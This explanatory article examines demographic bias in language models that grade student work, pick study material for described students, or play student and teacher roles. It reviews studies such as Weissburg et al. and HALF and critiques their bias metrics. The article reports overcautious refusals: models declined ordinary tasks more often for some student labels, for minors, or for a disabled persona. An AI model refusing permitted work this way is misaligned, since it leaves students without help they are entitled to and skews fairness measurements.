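# Demographic bias when language models grade and rank student work in teacher and student roles

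## How a language model grades, ranks and plays a role

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. If the prompt contains an exam question, a marking scheme and a student's answer, the model will return a mark. An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score, rank or choose among pieces of work. Researchers test these graders for demographic bias by keeping the work the same, changing only the student's apparent sex, race, income, disability or first language, and checking whether the mark changes. In related experiments, they study which learning material a model picks for a described student, and what happens when the prompt gives the model itself an identity.

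### Where AI grading is in use

The broadest figures come from a 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. On average, 36% of teachers had used AI in their work, according to an OECD country note, and 26% of those users assess or grade with it, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. That is somewhat under one in ten of all teachers. The share who grade with a language model could be a good deal smaller, because the survey's definition of AI also includes speech recognition and learning analytics. Rates also vary widely between countries. An OECD commentary on the same survey reports that, among teachers who use AI, at least half mark schoolwork with it in South Africa, Türkiye and Viet Nam, and 85% do in Uzbekistan, mostly without formal policies or consistent training.

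State examinations use a different technology. For its STAAR tests, the Texas Education Agency uses an automated engine to score written answers, then sends at least 25% of them to human scorers as a check. The state began this in December 2023, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine bases its scores on thousands of answers that people have already graded, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, told the paper that nobody there is "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT".

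England is more restrictive. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January by the exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) wrote that using AI as the sole marker in a regulated qualification breaks Ofqual's rules. Ofqual (2024) had already taken that position in its AI policy, which it revised in July 2026. Williamson did see promise in using AI to check human marking.

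Williamson also distinguishes trained engines from general-purpose models that work from a prompt. An engine that learns from human marks can pick up the markers' prejudices. According to Williamson, a prompted model avoids that source of bias but has whatever bias is in the huge body of text it was trained on, which the scoring system's developers can neither control nor fully specify. It may also give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Most experiments with stated identities use prompted models, so their results do not necessarily apply to a trained engine like the Texan one.

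### What goes into a grading prompt

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) includes a complete grading prompt for a third-grader's story about an astronaut. The prompt first gives the model the role of an accurate and helpful writing bot. It then presents the task the children received, followed by the story with all its misspellings. Next, it instructs the model to rate the story's writing conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, from 0 to 2 and to give feedback. It ends with a heading under which the model is to put the number.

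Hardy's prompt has no detailed rubric tying each score to something in the work. The model had little to go on beyond the score range and the phrase "developmentally appropriate". A reading question discussed elsewhere in the paper does have a detailed rubric. Pupils must name one character trait of a girl called Rose and give one detail from the story to support it. An acceptable trait earns one point and a supporting detail earns another, but an answer without an acceptable trait earns nothing. Applying even this rubric takes judgement. Hardy found that models often failed to distinguish "frustrated", a passing emotion, from a character trait, and explaining this in the prompt changed little.

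Prompt writers can also include sample answers with the correct verdicts attached. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes this as a way to steer the model towards a desired style of decision. If the verdicts come from human markers, the samples presumably reintroduce those markers' biases.

The output format affects what an experiment can detect. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a slight bias against a student either leaves the score unchanged after rounding or lowers it by one point, which is half the available marks.

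### Four tasks

Scoring one answer is the task closest to ordinary marking. The model gets one piece of work and returns a number, without seeing any other student's. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, the model scores a student's solution to a mathematics problem against a reference answer, and the score depends heavily on how the model treats missing steps and partial credit.

In a pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes the known trade-offs. Each answer gives the model a reference point for judging the other, and agreement with human judges tends to be higher than for single scores. But length and tone affect comparisons more, and the order of the two answers can change the result, so careful researchers run both orders. The preferences can also be circular, with A beating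 B, B beating C and C beating A, so a full ranking requires comparing every possible pair. For a class of 30, that is 435 comparisons, or 870 in both orders, compared with 30 requests if the model scores each answer once.

Ranking several answers in a single prompt avoids most of that computation and gives the model the most context, although an answer's position in the list can still affect its rank.

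Choosing material for a student differs from grading because the student has not written anything. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave models a short description of a student and several explanations of one subject at different levels of difficulty, and asked for the most suitable explanation. They averaged the chosen level over many subjects for each kind of student. They call this ranking, though the model selects only one explanation. A low difficulty level is not as clearly bad for a student as a low score, because material that is too hard can hold a learner back as much as material that is too easy, and there is no answer key for which explanation of gravity suits "a female student".

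### Four places where identity can enter

Take a student who has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14 and writes "2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5". The student forgot to multiply the 3, then solved the wrong equation correctly. (The right answer is 4.) How much credit the second half deserves is a matter of opinion, which gives a bias room to act. Identity can reach the grader of this answer in four ways:

| Where the identity sits | One-line prompt |
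|---|---|
| Student description | "A girl from a low-income family wrote this. Score it from 0 to 10: 2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5." |
| Identity cue | "Score this from 0 to 10. Name: Lakisha. 2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5." |
| Student role | "You are a girl from a low-income family learning algebra. Score this from 0 to 10: 2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5." |
| Grader persona | "You are a strict, retired headmaster. Score this from 0 to 10: 2x + 3 = 14, so x = 5.5." |

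A student description makes for a clean experiment because it is clear what the model was told, but it is somewhat artificial. Weissburg and colleagues concede that stating the characteristic outright may not match real use, but reply that models can pick up demographic details from student writing anyway. An identity cue is closer to what school software would pass along. It may appear alongside the work, like a name, or within it, as when the student writes "x gotta be 5.5" or mentions a particular shop in a word problem. Cues are harder to interpret because a first name can hint at ethnicity, class and age at once.

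Student roles and grader personas both assign an identity to the model. In a student role, the model acts as a learner and may solve problems or choose material as well as judge answers. A grader persona describes the person doing the marking and need not mention the student.

Many experiments also use a teacher role, in which the prompt tells the model to act as someone teaching or assessing a student. The prompt usually describes the student as well, but the role can have effects of its own. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) note that casting a model as teacher or student may shift its tone, reasoning and formality. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of "low-income" therefore has to keep the role fixed. If the prompts paired a low-income student with the teacher role and a high-income student with the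 student role, either income or role could explain a difference in the results.

### The matched-pair test

A matched-pair test submits the same work twice and changes only the identity information. Hardy did this with the astronaut story on 1 May 2024, changing a single word. ChatGPT gave the story 1 out of 2 when the prompt attributed it to a "White" student and 0 when it attributed it to a "Black" student. Hardy presents the result as a demonstration of how easily such a difference can appear. It does not establish that the word caused the difference, because each version was run only once and the same prompt may produce different marks from one run to the next.

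The remedy is repetition. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher submits the algebra answer five times under each of two labels:

| Label | Scores out of 10 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from a wealthy family" | 5, 5, 7, 9, 9 | 7 | 2 |
| "from a poor family" | 4, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6 | 2 |

The mean difference is one mark. The standard deviation measures the spread, roughly how far a typical score lies from its mean. For the wealthy label the distances from 7 are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2; their squares add up to 16, and dividing by four (one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives 2. Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, is the difference divided by the spread:

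$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s} = \frac{7 - 6}{2} = 0.5$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two means, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores. By Cohen's rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The measure lets researchers compare results across scales of 0 to 2 and 0 to 100, but it depends on the spread of the marks as well as the gap between the labels. A steadier grader might return 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 under the wealthy label and 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 under the poor one. The student still loses one mark, but d is now 1.4 because the spread is only about 0.7. When an experiment covers hundreds of essays of very different quality, the differences between essays widen the spread, so the same one-mark penalty yields a smaller d. The d values from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of spread, and the gap in marks is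 worth knowing in either case.

Neither number is enough to tell whether the gap is due to chance. With a spread of 2 and five scores per label, the mean difference has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of about 1.3 marks, which is larger than the gap. With a hundred scores per label, the standard error falls to about 0.3, and a gap of one mark would be hard to explain by chance. When an experiment uses many different answers, researchers can subtract one label's score from the other's for each answer before averaging, so that differences in the quality of the work cancel out.

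### A grader's ordinary errors

Graders also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with identity. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It counts each disagreement by its square, so that a two-mark miss weighs four times as much as a one-mark miss, and it allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared disagreement}}{\text{average squared disagreement if the marks were paired at random}}$$

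A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the question about Rose, Hardy reports 0.968 for human scorers and 0.495 for GPT-4.

Severity is how harshly a grader scores on average, whoever wrote the work. If human markers give three answers 1, 5 and 9 out of 10, a grader that returns 0, 4 and 8 is one mark more severe. A grader can also be too lenient, as in the study reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Score compression pulls marks towards the middle of the scale. A grader that returns 3, 5 and 7 for the same three answers matches the humans' average, but the best student loses two marks and the weakest gains two. QWK is about 0.96 for the severe grader and 0.80 for the compressing one. Both figures look good, but a reader can't tell from either one which students lost marks.

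### Why gaps between real students are weaker evidence

Suppose an LLM grader gives students who write in a second language one mark less, on average, than native speakers. The grader may be biased, or it may be responding to differences in the work, such as shorter essays or more of the grammatical errors that the rubric penalises.

Comparing the model's marks with human marks for the same essays helps only partly. Human markers have biases too, so a model that departs from their marks might be adding a prejudice or leaving one out. Williamson argues more generally that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish that marks are valid. Compression also distorts the comparison. The grader above halves every answer's distance from 5, so a group whose human marks average 8 receives an average of 6.5 and loses 1.5 marks, while a group that averages 6 receives 5.5 and loses only half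 a mark. The first group appears to be penalised three times as much as the second, although the grader had no information about who the students were.

Using identical texts rules out these explanations because the two submissions differ only in their label. But this tests only how the grader responds to the label. A grader that ignores the words "Black student" in a prompt could still mark down African American English, and swapping labels on an unchanged text would not detect that bias because the dialect is part of the text. One way to look for it is to write the same solution in two dialects, but the two versions might not be equally good.

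## Choosing explanations and solved problems for a described student

A model that chooses study material has no student answer to misread, so if it picks an easier text for one student than for another, the cause is either the description in the prompt or chance. Weissburg and colleagues built a large experiment on this simplification, covering both the teacher role and the student role, and published the final version in April 2025 in the *Findings* volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude in the abstract that bias is highest for income (jointly with disability on one of their two scores), lowest for sex/gender and race/ethnicity, and similar across all frontier models. The models do seem to treat the labels differently, but the comparisons of how large the biases are are much weaker, because the scoring method removes the size of the gap before comparing anything.

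### Labels, texts and prompts

Each prompt describes the student by one of 27 characteristics, such as "female" or "high-income", from six groups: race/ethnicity, sex/gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. As a check, Weissburg and colleagues added three reference labels, "beginner", "average" and "expert", since a model that matches difficulty to ability should place them in that order. Replacing the word "student" with "person" or "individual" made no significant difference. Using "man" and "woman" instead of "male" and "female" gave similar but weaker patterns.

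The material comes from five datasets:

| Dataset | Subjects | Levels | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | 26 | 5 | Explanations that GPT-4o adapted from videos in which an expert explains a subject to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert |
| News In Levels | 3,555 | 3 | Versions of a news story for learners of English |
| Generated (diverse) | 524 | 5 | Explanations that GPT-4o wrote from scratch |
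| Generated (WIRED) | 26 | 5 | The same, on the WIRED subjects |
| MATH-50 | 7 | 5 | Competition problems with solutions |

The total of more than 17,000 explanations counts the two sets on WIRED subjects about ten times, because the models saw the explanations for each of those subjects in ten random orders.

The meaning of "level" varies by dataset. Three versions of a news story about a meteor shower over northeast China all report the same event, but the easiest uses very short sentences and the hardest includes a phrase about particles that break off from an astronomical body. In the WIRED set, the content changes too. The easiest text on origami describes the paper crane, while the fourth explains how engineers fold solar arrays to fit inside a rocket.

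MATH-50 is a sample from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. It has 50 problems with solutions at each of five difficulty levels in each of seven subjects, from pre-algebra to precalculus. The model chooses between five different solved problems, not five explanations of one problem. In intermediate algebra, one level 1 option is to find the positive integer $n$ that makes $\frac{n}{2} + \frac{18}{n}$ smallest, and the solution takes two lines to get 6. One level 5 option is to find the remainder when $g(x^{12})$ is divided by $g(x)$, where $g(x) = x^5 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$. The answer is again 6, but the solution involves factoring several polynomials. Both problems are short and plainly worded, so a model can't sort them by how hard the English is.

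In the teacher role, the system prompt (the standing instructions) tells the model that it is a helpful teacher who personalises learning and should choose the most appropriate explanation "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic". A second message says which kind of student it is teaching and asks for the letter of its choice, without reasoning. In the student role, the system prompt tells the model that it is a student, the second message says which kind, and the model chooses for itself. In both roles, this label is the only information in the prompt that the model could use to estimate ability. Weissburg and colleagues shuffled the options, set the temperature (which controls randomness in the output) to 0 and turned off safety filters where they could.

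The three primary models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, which all date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Six other models went through some of the tests. The authors write that they ran every experiment on the primary models, but their list of runs includes the student role only for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only on News In Levels, so there are no student-role results for Llama or for mathematics.

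### From chosen levels to bias scores

The basic quantity is the mean choice value (MCV), the average level that a model chooses for one label:

$$\text{MCV}(m, s) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\,[\,m(C_t, s)\,]$$

Here $m$ is the model, $s$ the student label, $t$ a subject from the set $T$, and $C_t$ the shuffled options for that subject. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model chooses as follows for three income labels and five subjects:

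| Label | Levels chosen | MCV |
|---|---|---|
| low-income | 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.6 |
| middle-income | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| high-income | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 |

An MCV of 2.6 is moderately easy on a scale of five levels and nearly the maximum on a scale of three, so raw values from News In Levels and MATH-50 are not comparable. Weissburg and colleagues therefore convert each one into a normalised score, Z. They subtract the average of the label's group and divide by the group's standard deviation:

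$$Z(m, s) = \frac{\text{MCV}(m, s) - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the MCVs in group $d$. In the example the mean is 3.0. The three labels lie −0.4, 0 and 0.4 away from it, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3} \approx 0.33$ and Z scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Two summary scores follow. Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average distance of a group's Z scores from zero, and Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the distance between the highest and the lowest:

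$$\text{MAB} = \mathbb{E}_{s \in d}\,|Z(m, s)| \qquad\qquad \text{MDB} = \max_{s \in d} Z(m, s) - \min_{s \in d} Z(m, s)$$

For the three income labels, MAB is (1.22 + 0 + 1.22) / 3 ≈ 0.82 and MDB is about 2.45.

### What dividing by the spread removes

Now suppose the model is almost fair. Over 25 subjects, it always chooses level 3 for the middle-income student. It does the same for the other two students, except that it chooses level 2 once for the low-income student and level 4 once for the high-income student. The MCVs for the low-, middle- and high-income students are 2.96, 3.00 and 3.04. The gap between the low- and high-income students and the standard deviation are both a tenth of what they were, so the Z scores are still −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and MAB and MDB do not change.

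With two labels, MAB is always 1 and MDB is always 2, whether the gap between the labels is two levels or a thousandth of one. If the gap is $g$, each label lies $g/2$ from their mean and the standard deviation is also $g/2$, so one label gets a Z of 1 and the other a Z of −1. (With no gap, the formula divides zero by zero.) These values assume a standard deviation that divides by the number of labels. Weissburg and colleagues do not specify the divisor. If they used one less than the number of labels, MAB is always 0.71 and MDB is always 1.41.

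Their own sex/gender group seems to have more than two labels, since they remark that "male" scored above "female" without being the highest. Larger groups have some freedom, but not much. The squares of the Z scores in any group must average exactly 1, which confines both summary scores to fixed ranges:

| Labels in the group | Possible MAB | Possible MDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 2.12 to 2.45 |
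| 4 | 0.71 to 1 | 2 to 2.83 |
| 6 | 0.58 to 1 | 2 to 3.46 |

Within these ranges, the scores depend on how the labels are arranged, not on how far apart they are. In a group of six, MAB is 1 if three labels are together at the top and three at the bottom, and 0.58 if four are in the middle with one outlier on each side.

This undermines the claim that bias is highest for income. If the income labels were low, middle and high, their MAB could not fall below 0.82, while a group of six labels with much larger gaps could score 0.6. MDB is skewed in the other direction, because its maximum rises with the number of labels. The claim that all frontier models are similarly biased has the same weakness, since models will look alike on a score that can hardly vary. Even a perfectly fair model would not score zero, because its choices would still differ slightly by chance, and dividing by that small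 spread would produce an ordinary-looking MAB.

Weissburg and colleagues give each group's mean and standard deviation inside the plots in their appendix, so a reader can multiply a Z score by the standard deviation to recover the gap in levels, one experiment at a time. Their headline comparison does not use those gaps. Dividing them by the length of the scale instead of the standard deviation would have made the datasets comparable and preserved the size of the gap. In the invented examples, the difference between rich and poor would then be 20% of the scale in one case and 2% in the other.

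The significance test does not depend on Z. For each subject, the Friedman test ranks the labels by the level the model chose, then checks whether some labels rank higher more consistently than expected by chance. It gave p < 0.001 for every group. This is good evidence that the models respond to the labels, but poor evidence that they respond strongly, because with 3,555 news stories the test would detect even a very slight tendency.

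In nearly all the experiments, the pattern across the income labels closely matched the pattern across "beginner", "average" and "expert". The models apparently treated a student's wealth much as they treated a student's expertise. This is a better reason to worry about income than its MAB, because it would be a problem even if the gaps were small.

### Stereotype and reverse bias

Weissburg and colleagues call a difference stereotype bias if it follows a common stereotype and reverse bias if it contradicts one. They consider both harmful, arguing that students learn best at a particular difficulty.

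GPT-4o showed both stereotypical and reverse bias on the News In Levels dataset. It chose significantly easier versions for "female" students than for "male" ones, which follows the stereotype that boys are cleverer. But it chose harder versions for "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students than for "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones. In the other groups, the order of the labels didn't fully match either pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B mostly showed reverse bias in every group, though the details varied by dataset.

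In this part of the experiment, two of the three primary models tended to give disadvantaged students harder material, contrary to the common summary that language models give them easier material. Developers may have trained the models to avoid stereotypes and overcorrected, but nothing in the experiment tests that.

Similar patterns appeared in MATH-50, including the reverse bias for disability. Some of the news results could have an innocent explanation, because News In Levels is written for English learners. A model that picks a simpler version for a student from another country may be guessing at the student's English rather than their intelligence. That guess can't explain much in mathematics, where the options differ more in the difficulty of the problem than in the difficulty of the prose.

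GPT-4o's choices followed much the same pattern whatever the news stories were about. Weissburg and colleagues sorted the articles into seven topics by hand, and also used software to group them into anywhere from 4 to 70 clusters. Results varied more among the finest clusters, but each of these contained fewer articles and had wider error margins.

Many models placed the reference labels "expert" and "high-income" lower than expected in the choosing task. When Weissburg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify this, its answer was that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations, presumably meaning broad overviews. Its answers did not describe any other low-scoring label as "advanced", so the researchers treat these two as special cases.

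That conclusion seems premature, because a model's explanation of an earlier choice may not reflect what produced it, and the original prompt had told the model not to reason. More importantly, the reference labels were meant to show that a higher level means a higher estimate of ability. If an expert can receive an easier text than an average student, then an easier text for a female student does not necessarily indicate low expectations. The differences between labels remain, but their meaning is less clear.

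### The same labels in the student role

The student role tests whether a model treats "a low-income student" differently when it is told to act as that student rather than as the teacher. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in both roles for every group. The other two models tested in the student role, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed some variation for religion, income and national origin, but the overall trends were similar.

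On one set of news stories, three models from 2024 put the demographic labels in roughly the same order in both roles. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that the model does not distinguish between the roles and relies only on the label, which is more than this result supports. The comparison uses normalised scores, so it would not show whether the gaps were much larger in one role than in the other.

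The two prompts are also very similar. Both contain the same options and the same label, and neither includes the student's work or history. Results might well differ between the roles if the student-role prompt included past mistakes or the teacher-role prompt included a marking scheme.

### What replications on newer models add

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the choosing task in both roles on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They used 928 topics with five options each, drawn from the WIRED, generated and mathematics material. Each prompt combined a gender (male or female) with a background (Western, Arab or Asian), giving six kinds of student.

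They changed the normalisation. Where Weissburg and colleagues divided by the spread within each group of labels, Mekky and colleagues divided by a single spread for the whole model. A gender score based on two labels can therefore vary, and it ran from 0.00 to 0.83. These are the MAB values for their five larger models:

| Model | Gender, student role | Gender, teacher role | Ethnicity, student role | Ethnicity, teacher role |
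|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The role a model plays appears to affect its bias a great deal. GPT-4.1 shows no gender bias as a student but a fair amount as a teacher, and GPT-4.1-mini shows the reverse. Mekky and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that fairness depends on the role, with ethnic bias increasing in the teacher role for several models.

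But on the new scale, a model's gender and ethnicity scores seem to limit each other. The published figures are consistent with the spread being the standard deviation of six averages, one for each kind of student. In that case the squares of the six z scores again average 1, and that 1 is divided among gender, ethnicity and any effects specific to one combination, such as Arab women. In the student role, GPT-4.1-mini's gender score of 0.83 accounts for 0.69 (0.83 squared), which leaves little for ethnicity. In the teacher role, gender accounts for almost nothing, and the ethnicity score rises to 0.84. For five of the eight models, the gender and ethnicity scores changed in opposite directions between the two roles.

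A high ethnicity score may therefore mean only that gender mattered less. If a newer model barely reacted to either label, noise would determine how the total was split, and the scores would look much like these. The split would probably also change from role to role, as it does here. Mekky and colleagues describe confidence intervals in their method but print only the point values, so this is hard to rule out.

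The scale also weakens one of the main findings in the abstract of *HALF*, that reasoning models do worse in education. This finding rests on a single reasoning model, o4-mini, and on scores that can't show whether o4-mini shifted its levels by more than the other models did. The scores also can't show whether Western or Arab students got the harder material. Mekky and colleagues call their second score "mean directional bias", but they compute it as the highest z minus the lowest, which can never be negative.

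Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) provide more usable numbers in *Compounding Disadvantage*. They ran MATH-50 in both roles on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a whole profile instead of a single label. American profiles gave race, income, gender, disability, location, school type and college type. Indian profiles included caste and whether the student was taught in English. For each country, they sampled 100 profiles from roughly 5,000 possible combinations.

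They report Cohen's d as well as MAB and MDB. Unlike those two measures, Cohen's d shrinks when a gap shrinks relative to the ordinary variation in the data. Income had a significant effect in every model, dataset and country, with d between 0.21 and 0.81, which is small to large by the usual rule of thumb. Lower income went with simpler material. Although the range is wide, these results support the concern about income more firmly than the MAB ranking does.

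Gupta and colleagues found that most models gave disabled students simpler explanations, and that the effect nearly doubled in the student role. Both findings conflict with the earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o chose harder material for disabled students and behaved similarly in the two roles. Differences in the prompts may explain the conflict. One prompt included "disabled" in a list of seven or eight items, while the other described only "a neurodivergent student". The student role also differed, because Gupta and colleagues kept a system prompt that called the model an expert educational assistant and put the student identity in the second message, which gave the model two identities at once. Their choosing task also produced fairly little data, with one choice for each profile, subject and role, or seven choices per profile in each role.

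The results do not justify treating the two roles as interchangeable. GPT-4o's rankings in one dataset matched across roles, but the size of the disability effect on solved problems differed. None of the three experiments tested a model released in 2026, so how current models choose remains open.

### Refusals

In the experiment by Weissburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B sometimes refused to choose, and it refused more often for some student labels than for others. The researchers had turned off safety filters where possible, so the refusals probably came from the model's own training.

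A refusal leaves the student with no explanation, which is likely to be worse than getting one at the wrong level. Refusals can also distort the MCV. Suppose a model chooses level 2 for five basic subjects and level 4 for five advanced ones, regardless of the student's label, so the average is 3 for every label. If it refuses three of the advanced subjects for one label only, the average for that label falls to 2.6. The model would then appear to choose easier material for those students, even though it chose the same levels for everyone in the subjects it didn't refuse.

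Mekky and colleagues encountered this problem outside education. When they asked for film recommendations, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 refused more than 2,200 prompts, 99.4% of which described the user as a minor. They scored the empty outputs as low fairness, then warned that these scores reflect safety filtering, not demographic bias. But when discussing a mental health task, they describe the same behaviour as discrimination through unequal response rates. The second description seems more accurate for schools, where most students are minors. Their education test did not vary age, so it could not have revealed the problem.

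### Writing an explanation instead of choosing one

Weissburg and colleagues also had models write an explanation for a described student, on 207 subjects including sports, law, immigration and economics. They measured the result with three readability formulas and averaged them. The best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

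Text with ten-word sentences and 1.4 syllables per word scores at about grade 5, and text with twenty-word sentences and 1.7 syllables per word scores at about grade 12. Longer words and sentences raise the score, however hard or easy the idea is.

In the writing task, text difficulty rose in the expected order across the reference labels, averaging about grade 7 for a "child", 10 for a "teen", 13 for a "college student" and 20 for an "expert". A seventh-grade text is too hard for most children, but the correct order makes this task easier to interpret than the choosing task.

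Stereotype bias was more frequent here. All the primary models showed it for disability, income and national origin. Only Gemini clearly showed it for race, while Gemini and Llama showed reverse bias for sex/gender. GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students but wrote simpler ones for them. The models also often answered the "Hispanic" student in Spanish, though the prompt was in English and they answered every other student in English.

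Gupta and colleagues found gaps in the same direction and report them in grade levels, which are easier to judge than normalised scores. The gap reached 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, which differ in many ways at once. In a narrower comparison, students at India's elite engineering institutes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler if their profile listed a low income or an oppressed caste.

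### How far this bears on grading

One objection is that these tasks don't involve grading. A related objection is that the prompt tells the model to estimate a student's ability but gives it only a label such as "female" or "low-income". The models could only return a letter, so they couldn't ask the student a question as a human teacher would.

The test is still fair, because a model could have passed by choosing the same level for everyone, and the instruction to personalise did not force it to treat income as a sign of ability. But the instruction did encourage the model to use whatever it was told about the student. Any effect measured this way is probably close to an upper limit for that label, and may be much larger than the effect in the same model if it also saw a page of the student's algebra.

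Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the experiment resembles a first interaction, when a tutoring system knows little about the student. They add that the system may correct itself later, but that some students would have lost time by then. This is plausible for software that passes on a profile before any work begins. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because even a first message usually contains a question, and "what is a variable?" indicates a student's level better than any of the 27 labels. The later experiment with full profiles does not resolve this, because the profiles were nearly all social background and included no record of how the student had done. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling* varied the amount of information about the student and found that the size of the bias depended heavily on it.

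*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) fully describes that experiment, which crossed nine levels of detail with 15 demographic groups.

Weissburg and colleagues also reply that models can infer identity without being told it. But an inferred identity is less certain than a stated one, and it comes with other information. An experiment with explicit labels can show that a model would act on an identity if that identity were certain. It takes an experiment with names or real writing to find out how often a model infers identity with that much certainty, and whether it then acts on the inference.

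Even firm evidence about the levels a model chooses for students would not establish the direction of a grading bias. Suppose a model predicts weaker work from low-income students and picks easier problems for them. When it grades a low-income student's half-right algebra answer, the same prediction could lead it to deduct a mark because it treats the errors as a lack of understanding, or just as well to add one because the attempt is better than it predicted.

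## Language models playing students

The choosing experiments did not compare the models' choices with those of real students, so they can't show whether a model that picks an easier text as "a low-income student" is imitating such students accurately or repeating a stereotype. Exam questions allow a better check because they have right answers and sometimes come with records of how real students did. Most research on the student role therefore has the model answer questions or estimate their difficulty, and very little has it grade. The results still matter for grading because a model that can't set aside its own knowledge to answer as a weak student will probably also struggle to judge work as one.

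### What demographic personas did to test scores

In *Bias Runs Deep*, an influential early study, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told four models to adopt one of 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a Caucasian person", and then gave them 24 sets of questions on subjects from mathematics to law. None of the personas was a student. One version of the instruction was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking the model to guess how able a disabled person is.

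ChatGPT-3.5, the main model, scored 33% lower on average when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one, a relative drop equivalent to going from 60% correct to 40%. Gaps by race and gender were smaller, and the "man", "woman" and "Caucasian" personas did about as well as one described only as "human". Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. In some of them, the model wrote that a disabled person could not do the calculation, although when asked directly it wrote that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. Gaps between personas remained even on questions that the model answered under both.

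Instructions not to stereotype made little difference, but adding a qualification to the persona helped. On history questions, changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" greatly reduced the gap. The model had apparently inferred a level of ability from the label when the prompt didn't specify one. GPT-4-Turbo showed the least bias of the four models, with a significant drop on at least one dataset for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

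Later work suggests that some of these drops may have had little to do with stereotypes. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models personas with details irrelevant to the task, such as a first name or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. A favourite colour carries no obvious stereotype about ability, so a drop under a demographic label is not enough to show that the model holds a stereotype. The researchers also tested education levels from "uneducated" to graduate, where a difference would be reasonable, and found inconsistent or negligible effects on many tasks.

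The effect can also be detectable but very small. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), a student persona with a negative description did significantly worse than personas with positive ones, but the probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.0027 on average. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that frontier models' accuracy varied by at most 0.8 points between personas. Personas changed weaker models' accuracy more, in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B gained at least 8 points under every persona, probably because any persona prompted it to answer more carefully, while another model lost five to six points under every one.

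The large accuracy losses reported in 2023 therefore don't reliably predict how the strongest current models behave, although one benchmark on Igbo culture can't show whether such losses would still occur in algebra. Stable accuracy is desirable when the persona is "a disabled person", but not when it is a student who is supposed to make mistakes.

### Telling a model to be a weak student

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They used real test results to determine each question's true difficulty. In one task, the models estimated the difficulty of a question shown with its correct answer, and in the other they answered the question themselves.

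The researchers ran both tasks without a student role, and then with prompts to simulate a student of low, average or high proficiency. They said little about these students in the prompts, to test the models' own assumptions about them.

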